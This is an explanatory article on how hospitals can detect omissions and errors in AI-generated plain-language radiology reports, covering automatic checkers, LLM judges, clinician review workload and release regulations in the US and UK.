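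A needless scan usually means some worry, a lost day and a dose of radiation for the patient, while a missed cancer can be fatal. But developers can't solve the problem by telling a model to mention every finding and recommend a check-up for each, because that would replace a few serious omissions with thousands of false alarms. The faithful version of the invented chest CT report avoids both errors by giving the date of the repeat scan and the words "probably harmless" in the same sentence, and by recommending nothing for the cyst.

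## Automatic checks for missing and altered findings

Hospitals can use software to check each simplified report before the patient sees it. The checks range from simple word searches to a second language model that reads both the original and the simplified version. Most of them detect added or altered statements better than omissions, because a missing finding leaves no sentence to compare with the original. Researchers have rarely tested these checks on plain-language versions, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as proofreading radiologists' own reports.

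### Rewriting one section at a time

A tool can help prevent omissions by giving the model one section of a document at a time, which makes the model less likely to skip a whole section. Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, tried this on 20 German discharge summaries of heart patients. In May 2024 they had GPT-4o simplify each summary twice, once as a whole and once in four parts (diagnoses, account of the hospital stay, medicines and recommendations). Three doctors rated each result.

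| Doctors agreed that the text was | Whole text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |

The difference in completeness had a p-value of 0.055. If the two methods were equally complete, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

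The section-by-section versions were also much longer, with a median of 866 words, compared with 382 for the whole-text versions and 287 for the originals. The extra length may explain why they were more complete, but a patient might not read all of it. To protect patients' privacy, Rust and colleagues also removed the test results from the summaries before giving them to GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about findings on scans.

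For an imaging report, a tool could check the sections on the lungs, heart and abdomen in turn. It would have to skip empty sections, because the early Claude model that Tang and colleagues tested invented findings when a section contained only "Please see impression."

### Asking a second model what is missing

A hospital can also use a model judge to check the plain version against the source report. Judges are cheap enough to run on every text, but they are poor at detecting omissions.

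*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested LLM judges on 495 pairs of notes from medical appointments. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a judge scored the notes against a transcript of the appointment. On a scale where 1 means always giving the faulty note the lower score and 0.5 is chance, the judges achieved 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the question, taking a vote among several answers and optimizing the prompt automatically did not produce a usable check.

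Models also miss omissions in non-medical text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what the copy lacked. Models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores for deletions were 56.9% lower on average, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A likely cause is that a language model relates the words in its input to one another, and a deletion leaves no word to relate to. The copies in *AbsenceBench* were otherwise identical to the originals, whereas a plain version of a medical report changes nearly every sentence, which should make a missing one even harder to spot.

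LLM judges have done better at comparing one radiology report with another. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 planted one, two or three errors in copies of real reports by either inventing or removing findings. The judges then counted the errors by comparing each copy with the original. They found most of the invented findings but undercounted the missing ones when a report lacked more than one.

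The team measured the match between the judge's counts and the true counts with Kendall's τ, which compares reports two at a time. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 is a perfect match. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, τ was 0.91 for invented findings and 0.75 for missing ones. But in a set of chest X-ray reports where experts had marked the errors, judges did about equally well on both kinds (0.52 to 0.59), so the gap may depend partly on how the researchers planted the errors.

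A radiology report is close to a list of findings, which may be why these judges did better than those working from long transcripts. Giving a judge more time to reason does not reliably help. When Bologna and colleagues compared judges' overall scores with experts' scores, agreement for Claude Opus fell from 0.45 at a low reasoning setting to 0.20 at a high one.

### Listing every finding first

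A judge needs something specific to look for. The checker can therefore list the findings in the source report and then search the plain version for each of them:

1. List every finding in the full source report, with its place, size, severity, certainty and follow-up. Write "not stated" where the clinician gave no such detail.
2. For each detail, decide whether the plain version keeps it, alters it or omits it, and quote the words that show this.
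3. List every statement in the plain version and decide whether the source report supports it.
4. If a detail is missing or altered, or a statement is unsupported, have the model correct the text or send it to a person.

Applied to the defective 50-word version of the invented chest CT report, the procedure gives this result:

| Source report | Defective version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No clot in the lung arteries | "no blood clot in your lungs" | Kept |
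| Nodule in the right upper lobe | "in your right lung" | Less precise |
| Nodule is 7 mm | "tiny" | Size missing |
| Nodule is solid | "spot" | Type missing |
| Nodule is likely benign | "harmless" | More certain |
| Repeat CT in 6 to 12 months | Nothing | Missing |
| Aorta mildly dilated, 41 mm | Nothing | Missing |
| 15 mm simple cyst in the liver | Nothing | Missing |
| Nothing | "probably came from an old infection" | Unsupported |

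The faithful 88-word version would pass the check in every row. Eisinger and colleagues did a similar check by hand, comparing GPT-4's discharge letters against 72 items that doctors had chosen in advance.

The list has to record details as well as findings. If the check covered only whether the plain version mentions the nodule, "a tiny spot in your right lung" would pass, even though it omits the size and the repeat scan. The "not stated" entries help catch additions. If follow-up for the cyst is listed as "not stated", a plain version that recommends another scan for it contains an unsupported statement.

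*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also tested this approach on appointment notes. A program that checked facts one by one caught 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% at about a tenth of the cost, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts and the rest from requiring a separate verdict on each one. Neither method worked when the missing fact was repeated elsewhere in the note.

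Suppose a hospital simplifies 1,000 reports, 50 of the plain versions omit something, and both checks perform as they did on appointment notes. The fact-by-fact program would flag 38 versions, 12 of them correctly. The single prompt would flag 77, 18 of them correctly. With either check, most of the 50 faulty versions would reach patients. The checks could do much better on imaging reports, since these are short and their findings are easier to list, but no one seems to have measured this.

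A hospital also needs fixed rules for step 4, because different models give different grades for how much an omission matters. In the same study, two leading models graded the importance of details, and their grades agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher (0.66) between two models that used written grading rules, but these were a different pair grading a different set of details.

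### How many findings the list misses

The checker can't look for a finding that is not on its list. The first step therefore limits everything after it:

share of omissions caught = share of dropped findings on the list × share of those that the comparison flags

If the list includes 95% of the dropped findings and the comparison flags 90% of those, the check catches about 86% of omissions. A perfect comparison would raise this only to 95%. Findings missing from the checker's input will also be missing from its list, so a checker that receives only the impression section of the invented report will pass a version that omits the findings about the aorta and the cyst.

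Woo, Simon and colleagues (2024) provide the best early evidence on extraction in *Evaluation of GPT-4 ability to identify and generate patient instructions*. They refined a prompt on 50 reports from emergency patients, then had GPT-4 search 430 others for incidental findings likely to need follow-up. It found 99.3% of them, but about a quarter of its flags were false. The model invented no findings, though in 2.8% of cases it added recommendations it had inferred.

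Other studies have found more misses. Applied Radiology's *Study Finds GPT-4 Can Reliably Flag Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* describes a test in which GPT-4 looked for findings that a doctor must hear about quickly. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested two newer OpenAI models on 80 reports containing 29 incidental findings that needed follow-up.

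| Study and model | What the model looked for | Missed | False flags, as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues, GPT-4 | Definitely or possibly actionable findings | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Woo and colleagues, GPT-4 | Definitely actionable findings only | 4.8% | 22.7% |
| Applied Radiology, GPT-4 | Critical findings | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Applied Radiology, GPT-4 | Critical findings, outside set of chest X-rays | 1.7% | 17.4% |
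| Park and colleagues, GPT-4o | Incidental findings needing follow-up | 34.5% | Not given |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20b, told the body part | Incidental findings needing follow-up | 17.2% | Not given |

The miss rates in the last two rows include findings that a model detected but wrongly classed as harmless. Three of the five findings that GPT-OSS-20b missed were of this kind. One such report described a "tiny sub-6 mm lung nodule, follow-up if high risk", and the model gave too much weight to the reassuring part. The team attributed the other misses to human annotators overlooking words such as "stable".

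These models also worked from text in which separate software had already marked every lesion. When GPT-4o had to find the lesions itself, it marked only 37% of them, or 49% after seeing one example. A smaller model trained for this task marked 89%. GPT-4o had to mark the relevant words in the report, which chat models do poorly, so it might well have listed more lesions if it could have used its own words.

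Models do better when the prompt specifies what to look for. In AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT identifies incidental CT findings*, GPT-4 scored a perfect 1.00 for finding adrenal nodules and 0.91 for finding pancreatic cysts. A hospital could therefore add questions about common incidental findings to the general request for a list. A second round of checking may also help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had three models criticize each list extracted from the appointment notes. In a test on invented appointments, the lists contained 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down.

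Some hospitals already use extraction. *Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings* (2026) describes five American emergency departments where GPT-4o flagged incidental findings in 4,972 visits during the summer of 2025. Clinicians reviewed the flags in 1,864 of those visits and marked 99.25% as accurate. They saw only reports that GPT-4o had flagged, so this figure doesn't measure how many findings the model missed.

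### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes the plain version and checks it, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, a model that leaves out a widened aorta as too minor to mention may also leave it off the list of findings or accept its omission. The check then passes the text even though the finding is missing.

Suppose a model drops 50 out of 1,000 important findings when it simplifies reports, and the checker leaves 50 out of its lists. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, only two or three of the dropped findings will also be missing from the lists. If the same vague or unusual wording causes errors in both models, the overlap might be 25, and the checker would miss half of the omissions however careful the comparison. The checker's average accuracy is the same in both cases, so a hospital would have to test both models together to detect the overlap.

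Using a different kind of model as the checker should reduce the overlap in errors. Park and colleagues compared chat models with smaller models trained only to classify text. All the chat models correctly classified 12 lesions that both smaller models got wrong, while the reverse was true of five. A majority vote among six systems of both kinds was the most accurate method. On a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect, the vote scored 0.83 for findings that needed follow-up, against 0.73 for the best single system.

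Combining votes from several automatic judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Nearly all the judges of appointment notes were weak at spotting omissions, which may be why voting didn't help there. Agreement with people is not a complete safeguard either. In the Stanford experiment, the GPT-5 judge agreed with radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low.

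### Searching for lost numbers, sides and severity words

Software can check some details without a language model. It collects every number with a unit from the source report, along with "left", "right" and words such as "mild" or "severe", and flags any that are missing from the plain version.

In the defective version of the invented report, this search would find that "7 mm", "41 mm", "15 mm", "6 to 12 months" and "mildly" were missing, and so would flag problems with the nodule, the aorta and the cyst. It would not flag the faithful version, which keeps all five. The search takes very little computation, and because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, it isn't prone to the same oversights as the chatbot that simplified the report.

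The rules can't detect the loss of a finding that has no number, side or severity word, such as "gallstones" or "old stroke". They also miss details attached to the wrong finding. "Your nodule is 41 mm" would pass, because the source report gives 41 mm as the width of the aorta. The rules also can't detect that the model has played down a finding if the text still gives the measurement. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand* reports that GPT-4's versions downplayed a few findings.

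The software would raise false alarms too. It would report "7 mm" as missing when the model wrote "0.7 cm" unless its developers had programmed the conversion, and "likely" as missing when the model wrote "probably" unless they had listed the two words as equivalent. It would also flag every measurement that the model had deliberately replaced with an adjective, a change that Paschali and colleagues accepted as faithful. A hospital that wants to use the rule should first tell the model to keep all measurements.

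A language model can apply similar rules more flexibly. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) includes a prompt for checking whether a report's conclusion matches its findings, with examples of errors such as the wrong side, upper instead of lower, and "faint uptake instead of extreme". A hospital could adapt the prompt to compare a source report with its plain-language version.

But a checking tool's required output format can prevent it from reporting omissions. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) describes a tool that checks a report for conflicting measurements or sides (left or right) and must quote the erroneous statement. A missing finding has no such statement, so a hospital adapting the tool to catch omissions would need to let it quote the source report instead.

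### Detectors trained on planted errors

Developers can also train a model to find errors. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write pairs of chest X-ray reports, one correct and one with errors, and add errors to copies of real reports. They used most of these reports to train Llama 3 70B and the rest to test it. The errors were of four types: reversed statements ("no pneumonia" for "pneumonia"), left and right swapped, wrong descriptions of change, and dictation mistakes.

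Training raised the model's combined score for missed and false detections from 0.54 to 0.78, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 without training. The trained model still missed 24% to 36% of errors, depending on the type.

The team then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports and kept the 606 in which both detected the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one confirmed it in 163. Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the study didn't measure how many errors the models missed in the real reports.

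The detector proofreads original reports and has no category for omissions, though they easily entered its own training data. When the team asked GPT-4 to reverse a statement, it succeeded in only 63% of the reports they checked, and in most of the failures it left the finding out of the impression instead of contradicting it. Developers could train a detector for plain-language versions the same way, by removing findings from faithful versions and teaching a model to identify which are missing.

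### Similarity scores

A similarity score can help a hospital choose which texts a person should review. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score near 1 means that the texts are close in meaning.

*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) applied such scores to reports that were structured rather than simplified. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, sorted the contents of German reports into the fields of a standard form. Five trainee radiologists corrected 920 of the forms and found unsupported content in 11. All 11 had similarity scores below the 30th percentile for their type of scan.

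If the scores had no connection with unsupported content, the chance of all 11 forms falling in the lowest 30% would be about two in a million (0.3¹¹). But the method itself creates some of the connection, because the researchers compared each form with the version that the trainees had corrected. Removing an unsupported statement makes the two versions differ, which lowers the score. A hospital has no corrected version until someone reviews the text. Puttkammer and colleagues suggest comparing the output with the source report instead, but they did not test this. Reviewing the lowest 30% would also mean reading 276 forms to find 11.

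Among the 100 forms with the lowest scores, the main error was omission through incomplete copying in 63, wrong or misplaced content in 29 and unsupported content in 4. The researchers did not classify errors in the other forms, so the study doesn't show how many forms with omissions had high scores.

The method would probably work less well for simplification. In structuring, the output should closely match the radiologist's wording, so a low score suggests an error. A plain-language version differs from its source throughout, and leaving out a repeat scan might change the score less than all the added explanations do.

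The standard form can also make gaps visible, because the model has to write "not mentioned" in any field for which it finds no information. A plain version with fixed headings for the lungs, heart, blood vessels and liver could do the same. A reader who saw "Liver: not mentioned" would know to check the original, since the model writes the same words whether the radiologist omitted the liver or the model overlooked it.

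### Linking the plain version to the original

Some tools show the two texts side by side, with links between them, so readers can check for themselves. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes, split each summary into claims and match each claim to a passage in the note. Pointing at a claim highlights the matching passage.

They tested the design with 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council. Participants answered deliberately tricky questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the note or gone beyond it. They answered 12.5% correctly without the links and 70% with them. Participants had the original note in both cases, so access to it gave them little protection without links showing them where to look.

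The study did not test omissions, and links from the summary to the note can't reveal them, because a missing finding leaves no claim in the summary to link from. The tool can also link from the note to the summary. When readers hold down a key, it highlights every passage of the note that the summary covers, and any unmarked passage may be an omission. For the invented CT report, the sentences about the aorta and the cyst would stay unmarked. This view is off by default to keep the page uncluttered, so readers would see it only if they already suspected a gap. A version designed to catch omissions could highlight the uncovered sentences from the start.

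Doctors checked 159 of the links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. A link from "a tiny spot in your right lung" to the radiologist's whole sentence about the nodule would mark that sentence as covered, even though the summary left out the nodule's size. Doctors also checked and corrected the summaries and links, which took 10 to 25 minutes for a typical 150-word summary of a 300-word note.

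## Review by clinicians before and after release

Automatic checks pass some faulty texts and flag some sound ones, so a hospital still has to decide which simplified reports clinicians review and when. Each arrangement leaves different gaps in the review.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves every text | Radiologist or referring doctor, before release | Source report | Errors the clinician overlooks |
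| A clinician reviews only flagged or high-risk texts | Software or a fixed rule, then a clinician | Source report | Errors in unflagged texts, and any the clinician overlooks |
| Staff audit a sample after release | Clinician or quality team | Source report | Every error at first, because patients already have the texts |
| The patient uses a chatbot alone | The patient | The original, if the patient opens it | Most omissions and many plausible additions |

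Reviewing only some texts works if the hospital picks the right ones. It could, for example, send a clinician every report that recommends another scan. That would catch the hypothetical chest CT report even if nothing in its plain version looked wrong. Relying on automatic flags is riskier because the software may not check for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reprints the prompt for a checker that the research team's company used for appointment notes. The prompt states that "Omissions are NOT errors" and instructs the model not to flag them.

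An audit comes too late for the patients in the sample, but it can show that a prompt or model needs changing. The measured error rate depends heavily on the auditor. The same paper cites a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

Until an audit takes place, only the patient can catch errors in a summary. The American College of Radiology's leaflet *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports* warns that a summary can contain mistakes, and advises patients to ask about anything "unclear, confusing or worrisome". This advice does not help when a summary leaves out a nodule, because nothing in the text would prompt the patient to ask about it.

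### Tools that hospitals have used or tested

In the summer of 2025, Hanzhou Li and colleagues at Emory University gave 100 outpatients access to a web application built on GPT-5. They published the study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, and RT Medical, a radiology software company, describes it. Patients saw a summary edited by radiologists on the team, clickable explanations of medical terms, and an AI-generated video. Their median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5.

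The editors removed an average of 24.75 words from each summary and added 0.13. RT Medical describes the cuts as pruning excess language and potential hallucinations. If each patient had one summary, the editors added about 13 words across all 100 summaries. In the invented chest CT report, restoring the nodule's size and repeat scan would take 21 words. Either GPT-5 left out almost nothing important, or the editors rarely noticed or restored what it left out.

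When the team asked patients about summaries that no physician had edited, 28% said they would be "somewhat comfortable" with them and 26% "very comfortable". The other 46% did not say they would be comfortable.

AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* describes a randomized trial by Berigan and colleagues in which 99 patients received the standard report, a summary by Google's Gemini, a version from a commercial tool called Scanslated, or both simplified versions. According to the review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, 80% of the summaries needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements. The editing contributed to median delays of about three to four days before patients received the simplified text. The same review reports that fewer than 10% of texts needed professional revision in observational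 studies. Reviewers in the trial may have applied a stricter standard.

Stanford and Duke universities used Scanslated on a far larger scale, offering families a plain-language version of every children's imaging report through their patient portals between January 2024 and November 2025. According to RT Medical, the software matches the terms in a report to explanations that people have written and validated in advance, rather than writing new text as a chatbot does. Clinicians can therefore check each explanation once instead of checking every report. Using prewritten explanations makes invented advice unlikely, but the software can still match a term to the wrong explanation or have none for it.

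The University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, San Diego, built automated lay-language systems before chatbots became common, according to *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*.

### How many errors reviewers miss

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what the errors are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites one by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts with planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The paper also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports, an easier task because a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense.

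In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of AI summaries of hospital stays and medical appointments. The clinicians saw each summary beside its source text and had to highlight important content missing from the summary, then edit the summary. Without help, they found about half of the omissions. The study used GPT-5 to determine what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have considered some of the "missed" items unimportant.

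Three radiologists in China proofread 300 original reports for *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each report contained at least one error, such as a finding missing from the impression or the wrong side of the body.

| Study | Reviewers | Text they checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care doctors | AI drafts of messages to patients | About 25% to 33% |
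| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | AI summaries, beside the source | 50.4% of omissions |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Original radiology reports | 45%, 53% and 67% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Reports with words missing | 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |

None of these studies used plain-language imaging reports, and they scored reviewers differently. Wang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the radiologist also assigned it to the right category, so their radiologists probably noticed more errors than the table shows. But the reviewers in these studies knew they were looking for errors, and a radiologist who has already approved dozens of accurate summaries that day may pay less attention.

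Evidence from routine practice gives some support to that worry. Wang and colleagues also examined 95,582 reports from one hospital, where junior radiologists write each report and senior ones review it, and still found an error in 4.6% of them.

Reviewers may also defer to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI system's ratings. When the suggested rating was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 79.7%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%. The experiment shows that expertise is only a partial defence, although it concerned images, not text, and the suggested ratings were wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

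Warning reviewers that the chatbot can make mistakes may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people told that an AI system could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not told. Both groups were doing a simple classification task, not reviewing medical text.

### Reading the source report first

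A reviewer who starts with the plain version will naturally check each sentence against the source report. In the defective version of the invented chest CT report, the reviewer would confirm that there is no clot and that there is a spot in the right lung, and would delete the "old infection" because the source doesn't support it. Having checked every sentence, the reviewer may then approve the text even though it still omits the repeat scan, the aorta and the cyst.

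A reviewer who reads the original report first can note the clot result, the nodule, the aorta and the cyst, then look for each one in the plain version. A checklist does this more reliably if it covers details as well as findings, as the automatic version does.

The case for reading the source report before the simplified draft rests mainly on reasoning. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) raises the possibility that clinicians are less likely to detect "information that is silently absent" than a visible error. But in Biro and colleagues' study, doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. Model judges are clearly worse at catching omissions than false statements. No published experiment seems to have compared reviewers who read the source first with reviewers who read the draft first.

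The closest test of a checklist is the second half of the experiment by Bedi and colleagues. In 37 of the 75 reviews, software highlighted source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. Clinicians found 60.3% of omissions themselves, up from 50.4% without the highlights, though the difference could be due to chance. Including omissions that only the software highlighted, 79.0% came to the reviewer's attention. Reviews still took about 11 minutes each.

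But highlighting an omission doesn't guarantee that a clinician will fix it. Bedi and colleagues used a model to check the edited summaries and found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the highlighting. The clinicians may have judged many of the highlighted sentences too minor to add. A hospital could require the reviewer to accept or reject each one, which would at least show whether a finding was left out on purpose.

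Highlighting is also more practical for short documents. On chest X-ray reports, the software highlighted about two sentences per report and caught 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. On long discharge records, it had to highlight about two-thirds of the text to match that rate, so the reviewer would still have to read most of the record.

### The daily load for one department

Nobody appears to have published times for checking plain-language versions of imaging reports. Wang and colleagues' times for proofreading original reports are a rough substitute. The three radiologists averaged 33 seconds for an X-ray report, 72 for CT and 80 for MRI.

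Suppose a department produces 250 X-ray, 100 CT and 50 MRI reports a day. At those speeds, reading one text per report would take 2.3 hours for X-rays, 2.0 for CTs and 1.1 for MRIs, or 5.4 hours in all. This is probably too low, because the radiologists read only one text, while a reviewer has to check the plain version against the original and correct it. If that doubles the time, the department needs almost 11 hours of review a day, which is more than one full-time radiologist.

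The next table adds the errors that would go undetected. It assumes that 20 of the 400 plain versions each omit one important detail, and that unaided reviewers find half of these, as in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues. For the flagged texts, it uses results from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* on real notes from commercial products, which were worse in one respect than the results on planted errors. A checker that listed facts one by one flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which the researchers had found nothing wrong.

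| Arrangement | Texts read per day | Hours at proofreading speed | Faulty texts that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text | 400 | 5.4 | 10 of 20 |
| Every text, with likely omissions highlighted | 400 | 5.4 | At best 4 of 20 |
| Flagged texts only | 95 | 1.3 | 10 of 20 |
| Audit of 20 texts after release | 20 | 0.3 | 20 of 20 |

On these assumptions, reading only the flagged texts catches as many omissions as reading every text, in a quarter of the time. But the comparison is biased towards the software. The known omissions were found by automated searches, so they were probably easy for models to detect, and the table is based on the assumption that reviewers confirm every correct flag. If the checker performed as it did on planted omissions, a clinician would read only 15 texts a day, but 15 of the 20 faulty texts would reach patients.

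If an auditor checks 20 simplified reports a day, 5% of reports contain an error, and the auditor notices half of the faulty ones, the audit would find about one every two days. The hospital would then estimate its error rate at 2.5%, half the true rate. Adding a few reports with known errors to each sample would show how many the auditor misses.

A department could also save time by reviewing texts only when someone asks for one. AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension* reports that families at Stanford and Duke opened the plain version for 19.7% of MRI scans, 18.9% of CT scans and 5.4% of X-rays. At those rates, the department would review about 42 texts a day, which would take roughly 45 minutes at proofreading speed. But patients would wait for the review, and adults might ask more often than these families did.

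Experience with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages suggests that reviewing a draft can take up most of the time it saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, though reviewing and editing them may offset this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts, and that the unused ones added to their reading. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own writing but saved no time, because they were still responsible for the text and had to check all of it.

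Those doctors would have had to write the replies anyway, but most radiologists don't write plain versions at all, so every minute of review is extra work for them. Any time saved comes later. Yang et al. (2025) found that conversations between doctors and cancer patients fell from an average of 1,116 seconds to 745 when GPT-4 had simplified the imaging report. Saving six minutes would easily make up for a two-minute review, but the time is saved for the doctor treating the patient, not for the radiologist doing the review.

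### Whether to require sign-off, and from whom

Many researchers think that a clinician should approve every text. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* calls supervised use inside an institution "the only defensible model" until regulators provide something better. According to Yee, the Munich team recommends such tools only if expert review continues. In its study, radiologists corrected the simplified reports before patients read them. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of a study of AI-drafted messages, does not foresee a portal replying to patients without a clinician editing the text first.

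The opposing argument is mostly about staff. *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence* describes it as difficult, in the current medical system, to have radiologists produce patient-friendly reports. Checking is quicker than writing, but the load calculated above is still large. Sarah Preum, who worked on the Dartmouth study, warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Some developers are also more confident in their tools, including those of RadGPT, a system built specifically for radiology and covered in Radiology Business' *'RadGPT' system improves radiology report readability and is ready for 'immediate' use*.

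Many American outpatients open their report within hours of its release. If the approved summary arrives three or four days later, as in the trial by Berigan and colleagues, some of them will already have pasted the original into a chatbot. Requiring clinicians to approve every summary before release could therefore protect patients from errors in the hospital's summaries but expose more of them to unchecked errors from chatbots. Releasing an unreviewed summary immediately is also risky, because patients may trust it more if it carries the hospital's name.

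The evidence that reviewers miss errors weakens the case for having clinicians sign off on every simplified report, but doesn't defeat it, because a reviewer who catches half of the omissions still prevents real harm. A clinician's signature doesn't justify telling patients that the text is complete. Where staff are short, it seems better for them to focus on reports with a recommended follow-up, an uncertain diagnosis or a possible cancer than to skim every report.

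Opinions also differ on who should sign. The radiologist knows what the report means and could check the plain version within minutes of dictating the original, but may read the missing detail into a vague sentence because they remember the scan. The referring doctor knows why the patient had the scan, what the patient already knows and whether an earlier scan showed the same nodule. They could also notice a follow-up they had overlooked when comparing the plain version with the report. But a referrer who doesn't know the difference between a "solid" and a "ground-glass" nodule may approve a summary that blurs it.

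In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One physician found that the AI had changed the severity of a heart valve problem from "moderate" to "severe".

*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* recommends that the reporting radiologist or a governance lead sign summaries on a patient portal. This makes sense for accuracy because the radiologist can settle any doubt about the original report. The referring doctor would still have to tell the patient what happens next.

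### Rules on release

NHS England's *Clinical guidance for automation of results release in patient engagement portals*, published on 20 March 2025, gives the main responsibility to the clinician who orders a scan. That clinician must review the result, act on it and communicate it, and each report released directly to a patient carries a notice directing questions to them. The guidance asks hospital trusts to consider cutting the four-week delay before release, for example to two weeks, within 12 to 24 months of starting. It also tells trusts not to release radiology results at weekends or on bank holidays, so that patients can reach a clinician on the same day.

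The 2025 guidance covers the radiologist's verified report and doesn't mention AI-written versions. A trust that wanted to add them would have to decide who approves the text. The referrer seems the likely choice because they have the duty to communicate results, while the radiologist's verification applies only to the original report.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives hospitals a reason to have messages reviewed, but the exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer finds. A clinician could therefore quickly read and approve a summary that omits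 a nodule, and the patient might get no notice that AI wrote it.

As of January 2026, according to *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software and the EU's medical device and AI laws focused on diagnostic AI and offered little guidance on tools that explain results. Hospitals therefore rely on their own rules instead of outside certification. The review recommends that they tell patients about the AI, state that the original report takes precedence over the summary, and keep a copy of each summary with the model version and date. If a patient later discovers a missed follow-up, that copy would show whether the summary had mentioned it.

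American and European law both define a medical device largely by its intended purpose, so a tool meant only to reword a report is less likely to count as one than a tool meant to recommend a repeat scan. Language models make this distinction harder to apply, because they can add such a recommendation even when the developer meant the tool only to simplify the text.
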